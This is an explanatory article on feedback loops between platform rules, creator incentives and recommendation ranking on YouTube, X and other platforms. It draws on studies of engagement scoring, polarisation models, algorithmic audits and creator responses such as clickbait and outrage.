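# Feedback Loops Between Platform Rules, Creator Incentives and Recommendation Ranking

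## How rules, rewards and ranking form one loop

YouTube, Facebook and X carry posts and videos made by outside creators. Each platform's software selects and ranks what each user sees. The company that runs the platform sets rules about what creators may post, and it pays some of them. Creators notice what earns attention or money and adjust what they make. Users react to the new material, and the software updates its rankings based on those reactions. When the outcome looks bad enough, the company rewrites a rule, and creators adjust again. This is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point.

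### One video's trip round the loop

Suppose a woman who films home repairs uploads a twelve-minute video on fixing a leaking tap to YouTube. She is a creator, meaning anyone who supplies posts, videos or pages to a platform and can adapt them to what it rewards. (Researchers who study search engines call this role a publisher.) YouTube's ranking, the automated scoring and ordering of items that determines what each user sees, estimates how likely each potential viewer is to click and keep watching. It places the video high on some home pages and leaves it off others. The share of users' attention that the video gets as a result is its exposure. Some people click, a few watch to the end, and one leaves a comment. These recorded actions are engagement, and YouTube uses them to train its ranking.

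The creator also learns, because she can see her views and, as a member of the YouTube Partner Program, her share of advertising revenue. Her thumbnail, the still image that advertises a video, showed a flooded kitchen that never appears in the video. It drew twice her usual clicks, so her next thumbnail shows a collapsed ceiling. This is gaming, which means effort that raises an item's score without raising its value to users. Rival channels copy the trick. Disaster thumbnails then coincide with clicks more often in the recent records that engineers use to retrain the ranking model, so the retrained model gives the next such video a higher score. Eventually complaints reach YouTube's staff, who write a rule against misleading thumbnails and stop advertising on videos that break it. The creator changes her thumbnails again, and the loop repeats from different starting conditions.

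In an account of how it develops its rules, YouTube estimates that rule-breaking videos received only 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in one quarter. But the rules also affect creators who follow them, since anyone planning a video has to guess what the rules allow.

### From predicted engagement to a score

Scoring is easiest to see on X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 release back from the user's screen to its sources and described four stages. When a user opens the For You timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Machine-learning models predict how the user will engage with each post. Filters run before and after this step to remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety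 flag. The last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

The models do not estimate how good a post is. They estimate the probability of particular actions, fifteen of them in the version that X (2026) described in May, from a like or a reply to blocking the author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that this user takes action $k$, $w_k$ is the weight on that action, and $S$ is the score. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights.

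*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 25% chance of liking post B and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. Leaving other actions aside, A scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 under the 2023 weights and B scores 0.125 + 0.027 = 0.152, so A ranks first. Changing only the reply weight to 5 lowers A to 0.10 and B to 0.135, so B ranks first even though the user is just as likely to like or reply to each post as before.

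Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are "a judgment made by the platform". Creators can find out what the weights are. About a week after the August publication, the trade journalist Hutchinson (2026) reported them in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* as guidance on what to post, including the 20 points for copying a post's link, which is forty times the value of a like.

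The weights multiply predictions about one viewer and do not count what other people have done. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's blog post on the August code, explains. After the sum, the code makes further adjustments, one of which multiplies the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. Bekavac and Mayer found the same factor in the 2025 release, but only as a default that X can override on its live system. They also counted 13 places where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out.

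A higher score also doesn't increase exposure at a fixed rate, and outsiders know much more about how the score is constructed than about its effect. In 2023, Twitter boosted the scores of paying subscribers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* puts the resulting gain in reach between less than double and more than four times, depending on the user and the tweet.

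### The four governance levers

Platform governance means the rules a platform sets and enforces. It works through four levers, all of which YouTube uses:

- Removal takes an item or an account off the platform. YouTube may delete videos that violate its guidelines, give the channel strikes and, for serious or repeated violations, terminate it.
- Demotion lowers an item's exposure without removing it. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) describes its use on "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the rules but stops short.
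- Demonetisation takes away the right to earn from an item or a channel while leaving it online, as when YouTube suspends a channel's ability to run advertisements.
- Eligibility for payment settles who may earn in the first place. For entry to the Partner Program, YouTube sets a higher bar than it does for posting.

YouTube's own list is slightly different: removing, reducing, raising and rewarding. "Raising" means ranking authoritative news sources higher, the opposite of demotion, and "rewarding" covers both payment levers.

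Each type of rule acts at a different point in the loop and has a different effect on what the ranking model learns. Removal stops a video from collecting engagement. Demotion reduces its exposure and engagement, which also lowers the creator's income if that depends on views. Demonetisation alone leaves the video in circulation, so the model keeps learning from users' clicks, but the creator has less reason to make another like it. Eligibility rules act earlier, on people who have not yet earned anything and are deciding what kind of channel to build.

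### Each party as a system with a state

Researchers have a compact way of writing such a loop down. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, treat each party as a dynamical system, meaning something whose condition changes step by step in response to what reaches it:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

The state $x$ is whatever the party carries over from one step to the next. The input $u$ comes from the other parties, and $w$ represents outside disturbances. The update rule $f$ gives the next state, and $g$ gives the output $y$, which the others can observe. One party's output is another's input, which closes the loop.

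A content platform can be modelled as three parties, each with a state and an output. The recommender's state is its current estimate of what viewers like, and its output is recommendations. A viewer's state is their preferences, and their output is clicks and watch time. A creator's state is their decision about what to make or whether to stay on the platform, and their output is uploads. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) also uses this model and treats recommender design as a problem in control engineering, the discipline used to design thermostats and autopilots.

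A toy example from Dean and colleagues shows why a model needs a state. The state here is a viewer's attention span $x$, and the recommended videos have quality $q$. Attention fades but good videos replenish it, so $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + q_t$, and watch time is $q_t x_t$. While quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If the recommender then doubles the quality, watch time jumps to 4 at once. Attention climbs to 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4, so watch time approaches 8. A test that stopped after the first step would measure a doubling, although the lasting effect is a fourfold increase.

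Neither paper makes the people who write the rules a party in their own right. De Pasquale and colleagues come close, with a slow layer that chooses exposure targets for a fast ranking layer to meet, but they do not model how a company arrives at a rule. The fourth party here is an addition to their scheme:

$$x^p_{t+1} = f^p(x^p_t,\; y^r_t,\; y^v_t,\; y^c_t,\; w_t)$$

The platform's state $x^p$ holds the rules in force and what staff currently believe about problems on the site. The platform's inputs are the outputs of the recommender ($r$), the viewers ($v$) and the creators ($c$), plus outside events, which sometimes matter most. For example, YouTube says it quickly banned claims linking 5G to Covid-19 after they led to damage to phone masts across the United Kingdom. The platform's output is the rules as staff enforce them and the weights in the score. This output becomes an extra input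 to the recommender and the creators.

This fourth party's own decisions can affect the information it receives. Google's *Transparency Report* (Google owns YouTube) explains that YouTube estimates the share of views going to rule-breaking videos by sending a sample to reviewers, and that the figure will rise if the guidelines expand to cover a new type of content. A rise can therefore come from the rule-writers' last decision, with no change in what creators post.

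This notation specifies what connects to what, but not how strongly. Dean and colleagues reviewed the models that fit their scheme and found that researchers had mostly studied viewers and creators separately and had given little attention to monitoring interactions on real platforms.

### What loops can do

A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and the usual example is a popular video: exposure brings clicks, clicks raise its predicted relevance, and higher predicted relevance brings more exposure. A balancing loop counteracts a change. For example, YouTube's goal, according to Google (2022), was to keep views of borderline videos from recommendations to people who don't subscribe to the channel below 0.5% of all views. If that share rises, stronger demotion should bring it down.

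Loop gain is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop divided by its size at the start. Suppose a lucky mention brings a video 100 extra views this week, and those views raise its ranking enough to bring 50 more next week. The gain is 0.5. The following weeks bring 25, then 12.5, and the total approaches 200. In general, a disturbance $d$ with a gain $G$ between 0 and 1 adds up to $d/(1-G)$. With a gain of 1.1, the weekly extra grows instead and reaches about 259 views after ten trips. In a balancing loop, the disturbance comes back with its sign reversed, so the gain is negative.

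In a runaway effect, a small initial difference grows until some limit stops it. For example, suppose two channels post near-identical clips of the same goal within a minute of each other. One happens to get the first few clicks, then most of the recommendations, and its clip keeps gaining views until everyone who cares about the match has seen it.

The system is in equilibrium when no creator gains by changing content and the platform has no reason to change its model or rules. For example, every cookery channel might make ten-minute videos because shorter or longer ones would earn less, while neither retraining the model nor a staff review gives the platform a reason to change anything. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome, since viewers may still want the recipes to take three minutes.

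Delay is the time between a cause and its effect further round the loop. A creator who loses advertising on a video today may already have filmed three more of the same kind. In a balancing loop, delay can let a correction continue after the problem has gone, and the system may then oscillate, repeatedly overshooting its equilibrium. The oscillation can die out, persist or grow. For example, moderators tighten a comment filter after a wave of spam, users complain that their comments have vanished, moderators loosen the filter, and the spam returns.

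### Fast parts and slow parts

The delay on a real platform varies by component. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025), an engineering paper, is a useful guide to delay in the ranking model. It proposes an update schedule and compares it with existing ones. For rules, YouTube in 2019 described months of work on a new hate-speech policy, a launch in early June, and automatic detection that would improve as reviewers removed more videos under the policy.

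| Part of the loop | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Serving recommendations | Seconds or minutes | De Pasquale and colleagues |
| Updating the ranking model | Under an hour for small local adjustments, hourly for full synchronisation, days or weeks for complete retraining | *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* |
| Creators giving up; viewers' opinions shifting | Weeks or months | De Pasquale and colleagues |
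| Drafting a rule on a complex issue | Up to several months | YouTube |
| Testing a new rule with moderators before launch | Up to a few months | YouTube |
| Bringing enforcement to full strength after launch | Up to several months | YouTube |

The figure for creators is the weakest of these. De Pasquale and colleagues mention it only in passing, and it refers to the decision to stop producing altogether. Creators must be able to change some habits faster, since a new title or thumbnail takes an afternoon. The speed of governance also varies. Once a rule is established, software flags suspect videos and moderators routinely confirm or reject them, but training both on a new rule takes months. A platform can change a score weight easily, as Li and Gao point out, and doing so requires no moderator training.

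If six months pass between the first warning about misleading thumbnails and working enforcement, a ranking model that updates hourly will have updated more than 4,000 times, and a creator who uploads weekly will have made 26 videos. Staff will then be enforcing a rule on the creator's 27th video that they drafted with only the first few in mind.

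## How ranking turns small leads into large ones

Between rule changes, a ranking model keeps learning from clicks that its own earlier rankings helped produce, so exposure and engagement reinforce each other.

Viewers can click only on what they see, so a video that few people have seen gets few clicks. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a missing click may mean the viewer wasn't interested or never came across the video. If the model treats it as lack of interest, it ranks the video low again, and the video keeps getting few clicks. Position makes this worse because people pay most attention to the top of a list. Two videos with nearly equal scores can therefore get very unequal attention, even if the model predicts every viewer's interest perfectly.

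### Two equally good videos

The following example is an illustration and not any platform's formula. Two equally good videos compete for one audience. If video A gets a share $s$ of the engagement in one round, its share of exposure in the next round is

$$s' = \frac{s^g}{s^g + (1-s)^g}$$

Because the videos are equally good, engagement then splits in the same proportion as exposure, and $s'$ becomes the new $s$. The exponent $g$ sets how strongly ranking favours the leader. Suppose chance gives A 55% of the first clicks:

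| Round | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 55% | 69% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 55% | 83% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 55% | 96% |

The arithmetic is simpler in odds, meaning A's share divided by B's. Each round raises the odds to the power $g$. With $g = 2$, odds of 1.22 become 1.49, then 2.23, 4.98 and 24.8. With $g = 0.5$, each round takes the square root of the odds, which moves them back towards 1. With $g = 1$, A keeps the lead it got by chance. While the lead is small, each round multiplies it by about $g$, so $g$ is the loop gain.

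Real videos differ in quality. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) adds this to a similar model, in which customers try a product before deciding whether to buy it. The probability $p_i$ that the next purchase goes to product $i$ is proportional to three factors multiplied together:

$$p_i \propto \phi_i^{\,r} \cdot q_i \cdot v_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the product's market share, $q_i$ is the chance that someone who tries it buys it, $v_i$ is the visibility of its position on the page, and $r$ plays the same role as $g$. The positions stay fixed. If $r$ is below 1, the market converges to a single equilibrium regardless of what happened early on. If $r$ is exactly 1, the product with the highest $v_i q_i$ eventually takes the whole market. If $r$ is above 1, one product usually takes the whole market, and early luck helps decide which one.

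A feedback loop can magnify differences in quality without giving one product the whole market. For $r$ below 1, setting $p_i = \phi_i$ gives equilibrium shares proportional to $(v_i q_i)^{1/(1-r)}$. Suppose two products are equally visible and one is 10% better. The better one settles at 55% of the market if $r$ is 0.5, and at 72% if $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ is 2, the better product has a tipping point at a share of about 48%. When the worse product starts with 53%, the better one starts below that point and can lose the whole market.

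### Eight histories of the same songs

A platform has only one history, so nobody can check whether last year's hit would become a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a music website, Music Lab, and running several copies of it in parallel. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. The rest went into one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where every song started with zero downloads and visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded it.

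The two experiments had 14,341 participants in all. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, a simple form of popularity ranking.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than chance would explain. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

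Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment. This comparison is weaker than the one between randomly assigned groups because the page layout and the mix of participants also changed. In the first experiment, 36% of participants were female, compared with 74% in the second. The researchers doubt that the change in recruitment mattered much.

Inequality and the differences between worlds both levelled off as more visitors arrived, and no song was on its way to taking the whole market. This looks more like $g = 1$ than the other cases in the table, since early leads neither faded nor grew without limit. But each world had only about 700 visitors, so a slow trend could have gone unnoticed.

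A lead can last even if it is fake. In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, though not for the market as a whole. De Pasquale and colleagues cite the rewards of early engagement as a reason people pay for fake clicks.

Music Lab isolated the effect of showing people a popularity signal, because it had no personalised ranking and the bands could not respond to their results. Its designers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets.

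### Viewers whose interests move

So far the viewers' tastes have stayed the same. De Pasquale and colleagues also describe a model in which recommendations change them. The platform offers one kind of content, such as political news. A viewer's opinion $x$ runs from 0, strong disinterest, to 1, strong interest, and each recommendation $r$ pulls the opinion part of the way towards itself:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\,r_t$$

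The platform matches content to opinion crudely, showing $r = 1$ to everyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and $r = 0$ to everyone else. With $\alpha = 0.1$, two viewers who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach 0.84 and 0.16 after ten recommendations, and they keep moving towards 1 and 0.

If the platform replaces the matched recommendation, with probability $\varepsilon$, by one drawn at random from the whole range, the average recommendation to a viewer above 0.5 falls from 1 to $1 - \varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that viewer's opinion fluctuates around 0.9, and the opinion of the viewer below 0.5 fluctuates around 0.1, as long as each stays on the same side of the middle. A run of contrary recommendations can carry a viewer across 0.5, and then the pull reverses. Randomising therefore keeps opinions away from the extremes but leaves most of the gap in place. De Pasquale and colleagues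 simulated 100 users and found that more randomness reduced both polarisation and engagement. They measured engagement as $x$ times $r$, which gives zero for an uninterested viewer who receives perfectly matched content, so the size of that trade-off is a poor guide to real platforms.

This result depends on the assumption that seeing content moves people towards it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 people in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and moved opinions on several political questions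 in a conservative direction, while switching the other way had no comparable effect.

The algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after it was turned off, which plausibly explains the asymmetry. The list of accounts a user follows is part of their state, so a temporary change in exposure can outlast the ranking that caused it. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on which party people identified with, so the experiment is evidence of a shift in some opinions, but not of the move to the extremes that the model predicts.

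Engagement may also be a misleading signal of what people want. Rand and Hendrix (2025), in *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms*, interviewed Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University who had an eating disorder and found her Instagram feed full of food and exercise. She suspects that recommenders treat obsessive viewing as a strong preference and show more of the same content, which deepens the obsession. She offered no measurements to support this hypothesis.

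### A user base that tips

Recommendations can also change who stays. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform has 1,000 users, 495 in group 1 and 505 in group 2. Each user in group 1 has a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, and each user in group 2 has a 50% chance. Users who receive none leave, and newcomers replace them. Newcomers resemble existing users, so a newcomer's chance of belonging to group 1 equals group 1's current share, $p$.

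If every user goes through this once per round, the expected share of group 1 follows

$$p_{t+1} = p_t\,\bigl[\,1 + (a_1 - a_2)(1 - p_t)\,\bigr]$$

where $a_1 = 0.4$ and $a_2 = 0.5$ are the two groups' chances of a recommendation. Group 1 falls from 49.5% of users to about 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty.

The ten extra users in group 2 contribute almost nothing to group 1's decline. If both groups had the same chance of a recommendation, group 1's expected share would stay at 49.5%. With chances of 40% for group 1 and 50% for group 2, group 1 would shrink even if it started with a 90% share. The gap here grows from a small but permanent difference in service, whereas in the example of the two videos it grew from a small head start. If the platform made a fifth of its decisions at random, with equal odds for everyone, the difference in service would shrink from ten percentage points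 to eight, and the decline would slow but continue.

### When users and creators both move

*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models a platform where both users' preferences and creators' styles change. It represents each user's preferences and each creator's style as arrows of length one, $u_j$ and $v_i$, in a space of several dimensions. The inner product $\langle u_j, v_i\rangle$ measures how well they match. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

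In each step the recommender picks one creator for every user, usually favouring good matches. The users then move:

$$u_j \leftarrow \mathcal{P}\bigl(u_j + \eta_u\, f(v_i,u_j)\, v_i\bigr)$$

The function $f$ has the same sign as the inner product, so users move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. $\mathcal{P}$ rescales the arrow to length one, and $\eta_u$ sets the speed. Each creator responds to $J_i$, the set of users who received their work:

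$$v_i \leftarrow \mathcal{P}\Bigl(v_i + \frac{\eta_c}{|J_i|}\sum_{j\in J_i} \mathrm{sign}\langle u_j,v_i\rangle\, u_j\Bigr)$$

Creators thus drift towards the people who like them and away from those who don't. The rule does not account for deliberate strategy, which the next section covers.

Lin and colleagues proved that this system polarises from almost any starting point if every creator always has at least some minimum chance of reaching every user and nobody moves too fast. All the arrows end up in one cluster or in two opposite ones, however many dimensions the space has. They first showed that once all the arrows lie close to a single line, every recommendation pulls a user towards one end or pushes them towards the other, so nobody leaves the line. They then showed that from almost every starting point, some finite sequence of recommendations brings all the arrows close to a line.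 Each recommendation in that sequence has a positive probability, so the sequence will eventually occur.

The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, but in simulations with 100 users and 50 creators, 1,000 steps were usually enough.

Common ways of adding diversity fail here because they leave the theorem's conditions in place. Mixing in a few random recommendations guarantees every creator a minimum chance of reaching every user, which is the condition that leads to polarisation. A bonus for varied recommendations also leaves every creator able to reach every user. In the simulations, more uniform recommendations sped up polarisation because they gave creators overlapping audiences, which pulled them all in similar directions.

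This seems to contradict the interest-drift model, in which randomness helped. The two models make different assumptions about how people react to content that doesn't suit them. In the interest-drift model, every recommendation attracts the viewer, so a contrary one draws them back towards the middle. In the model by Lin and colleagues, people recoil from what they dislike, so a contrary recommendation drives them further away. Whether random exposure moderates or polarises people therefore depends on how they actually react, which can't be determined from either model.

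Top-$k$ recommendation, which shows each user only the $k$ best-matching creators, can prevent the collapse. Because the other creators never reach that user, separate groups stop influencing each other. With $n$ creators, as many as $n/k$ clusters (rounded down) can persist indefinitely, or ten clusters for 50 creators and $k = 5$. Lin and colleagues measured polarisation on an index that reaches 1 when all creators lie on a single line. In the simulations, the index was 1.00 when all 50 creators were available to every user, 0.50 with $k = 10$ and 0.35 with $k = 5$.

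However, the measured diversity of each user's recommendations fell from 0.42 to practically zero. The platform as a whole stays varied because different users now see different things. Polarisation was also weaker when some user characteristics, such as age, could not change. Lin and colleagues suggest this as one reason why real platforms are less polarised than the theorem predicts.

### What live feeds show a fixed viewer

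Researchers use automated accounts to isolate the effect of ranking, because they can control what those accounts watch. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used real people's browsing records in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three each followed a fixed rule, choosing the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. Comparing these three with the first bot separates the recommender's effect from the user's own choices.

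The 125 sampled histories came from people ranging from centrists to heavy viewers of far-right channels. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, and it did not grow noticeably as the bots watched more. A test on far-left viewers gave similar results.

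In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist person's history. Within about 30 videos, their sidebars looked like a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed an occasional far-right video after 90. A longer far-right history of 120 videos slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. So YouTube's estimate of a viewer did not sustain itself once the viewing changed.

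These results count against the idea that YouTube's ranking pushed people to extremes in that period. They are less informative about interest drift, since a bot has no opinions to change. The real histories may also reflect earlier recommendations, because the people behind them were already using the site. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that their data cover only desktop use, and that they compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

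In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 accounts that watched, liked and bookmarked every video matching their assigned interests. Matching videos quickly rose to about 70% or 80% of the feed, then levelled off. The mix of videos within that share depended on the topic. Accounts that started with an interest in US politics, and also watched cooking videos when these came up, received 5,117 political videos, and the ratio of politics to cooking held steady. Accounts that started with climate change received six videos on it, and cooking took over. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the difference, because vaccination, which also faded, is about as popular a topic on TikTok as US politics. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) cites similar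 findings that short-video recommendations move quickly from controversial starting points to apolitical material.

By contrast, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) found that X's For You feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed of the same accounts. The study ran 1,120 accounts in the weeks after the November 2024 US election. A language model selected each account's likes and follows according to a fixed political and demographic profile. For right-leaning profiles, the For You feed also contained less left-leaning content than the chronological feed.

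The findings on YouTube and X conflict less directly than they seem to, because the studies used different baselines. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared YouTube's recommendations with what a person had chosen to watch, while Morosini and colleagues compared X's with a chronological list of posts from followed accounts. A feed could be milder than a partisan's own choices and still be harsher than a chronological list.

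### What stops a lead from growing

The simplest limit is that a share cannot exceed 100%, and a personalised feed usually stops well short of that. Even after TikTok had identified the politics accounts' interests, about 10% to 20% of the videos in their feeds fell outside those interests. Twice in the first week, the share of matching videos in these feeds dropped to about 20% while TikTok tried other material. This gives competing items a chance to collect clicks.

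A popular post on X cannot keep its lead for long, because X filters out old posts and those a user has already seen. A lasting advantage has to belong to something that outlives a post, such as an account with many followers.

Some engagement would have happened without the recommendation. A fan who checks an artist's page every week will play the new album whether or not Spotify puts it on the home screen. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) describes a live test on millions of Spotify users, in which a new targeting method cut recommendations shown by 7% with no statistically significant fall in consumption of recommended content. Spotify selected which recommendations to drop, so the result doesn't apply to the average recommendation. But it means that records of what people played after a recommendation overstate what the recommendation caused, so estimates of loop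 gain from those records will be too high.

Finally, the company can change its recommender. YouTube did so in 2019 and claimed that this cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues collected their data after that change, so the moderating effect they found may be partly due to it. They could not test this because nobody outside YouTube can run the old version.

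## How creators respond to attention and money

Creators, like the ranking model, learn from engagement. Researchers have measured how strongly ordinary users respond to likes and shares. They know less about creators who plan their work around the ranking, and most of what they know comes from game theory.

### Likes and the pace of posting

A laboratory rat that can press a lever for food at any time presses faster when food comes more often, because it misses more food with each idle minute. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums, two about fashion and one about gardening.

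Their model treats the gap between two posts as a compromise. Posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting means going without likes. In a simple version of this idea, a gap of length $\tau$ costs $C/\tau$ in effort and $\bar R\,\tau$ in missed likes, where $\bar R$ is the average rate of reward. The total cost is lowest at

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{C/\bar R}$$

so a 1% rise in the reward rate shortens the best gap by about 0.5%. People don't know $\bar R$ in advance. In the model, they compare the likes on each post with what they expected, then adjust both their expectations and their pace.

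On Instagram, a 1% rise in a user's estimated reward rate was associated with 0.34% shorter gaps between posts. Gaps were about 18% shorter, or roughly eight hours, when the rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter. The learning model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady rate.

These are correlations, and someone on holiday may post more and also get more likes because their pictures are better. To test for cause and effect, Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that seemed to come from other participants. The researchers gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. The experiment shows that likes affect how often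 people post, though only over a few minutes and with nothing at stake.

Habit also affects how often people post. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of posting by 2,696 Twitter users. The best-fitting models combined reward learning with a tendency to keep to one's recent pace regardless of likes, and they also fitted better than the 2021 model. Frequent posters relied slightly more on habit. The most active accounts may therefore be slow to react when a platform changes its ranking, although Turner and colleagues did not study such a change.

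### Learning to express outrage

Both of those studies only count posts. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues examined the content of posts in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

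When likes and shares for a Twitter user's outraged tweets doubled, they expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The estimate controls for how much the user tweeted, their follower count and the feedback on their other tweets. The effect was smaller for users with a long history on Twitter, who may have already adjusted.

Taken alone, this figure implies a low loop gain. A burst of outrage would be just as strong the next day only if a 3% rise in outrage doubled its likes and shares, through ranking and audience reactions. But the figure covers only one day's response, and years of steady reward could change people's behavior much more.

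Two experiments with 120 participants each tested whether likes affect what people post. Participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them increasingly often. In the second, neutral tweets earned more likes for half the participants, who learned to choose those instead. People can therefore learn from likes to express either more or less outrage. Because participants had an incentive to collect likes, the experiments are better evidence that people can learn from likes than that they care about them in daily life.

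Before choosing, participants had scrolled through twelve tweets from a supposed new network. Those who saw nine outraged tweets chose outrage over a neutral tweet by about five to one on their first turn, while those who saw only neutral tweets chose a neutral one by about 1.7 to one. The group that saw outrage then learned less from likes, perhaps because they had already learned from the feed what the network approved of. Twitter users in ideologically extreme networks also expressed more outrage and responded less to feedback. Ranking can influence creators both through the likes their own posts get and through the posts it shows them.

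### Why quality and clickbait rise together

Someone who picks up outrage from likes need not have a plan. A professional creator may work out what the ranking rewards and divide her effort accordingly. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this decision as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality $q$, which viewers like and which is expensive to produce. She also chooses an amount of gaming $b$, such as a sensational headline, which viewers dislike and which is cheap. In a version based on Twitter, the item's engagement $M$, its benefit to a viewer $u$ and its cost to the creator $c$ are

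$$M = q + b, \qquad u = q - \frac{b}{t} + \alpha, \qquad c = q + \gamma b$$

Here $t$ is the viewer's tolerance for gaming, $\alpha$ is the benefit of an item that took no effort, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, is the cost of gaming relative to quality. Viewers refuse any item with a negative $u$. The platform recommends the remaining item with the highest $M$, and that item's creator earns 1. Every creator incurs her costs, whether or not her item is recommended.

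Gaming raises engagement more cheaply than quality does, so a creator adds only enough quality to stop viewers from leaving. Setting $u$ to zero gives that minimum:

$$q = \max\left(0,\; \frac{b}{t} - \alpha\right)$$

If $t$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, an item with $b = 1.5$ needs a quality of 0.5, and an item with $b = 2$ needs a quality of 1. The highest-quality items therefore also have the most clickbait. When viewers differ in tolerance, the relationship between $b$ and quality is different for each type of viewer, and the pattern may not hold for the platform as a whole.

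Creators randomise their choices in equilibrium, because a rival could narrowly beat any predictable item. The following table applies Immorlica and colleagues' equilibrium formulas to two creators and identical viewers, again with $t$ and $\alpha$ equal to 1:

| Ranking by | Cost of gaming, $\gamma$ | Average quality seen | Average benefit to viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
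| Engagement | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random choice | Any | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Under engagement ranking, viewers see lower-quality content when clickbait costs more to produce. A creator won't spend more than the 1 she can win. If clickbait is free, she can spend all of that on quality and reach $q = 1$ with $b = 2$. If each unit of clickbait costs $\gamma = 0.5$, she can reach at most $q = 1/3$ with $b = 4/3$, because the clickbait alone costs 2/3. She can't save money by dropping the clickbait, because a rival who kept it would outrank her.

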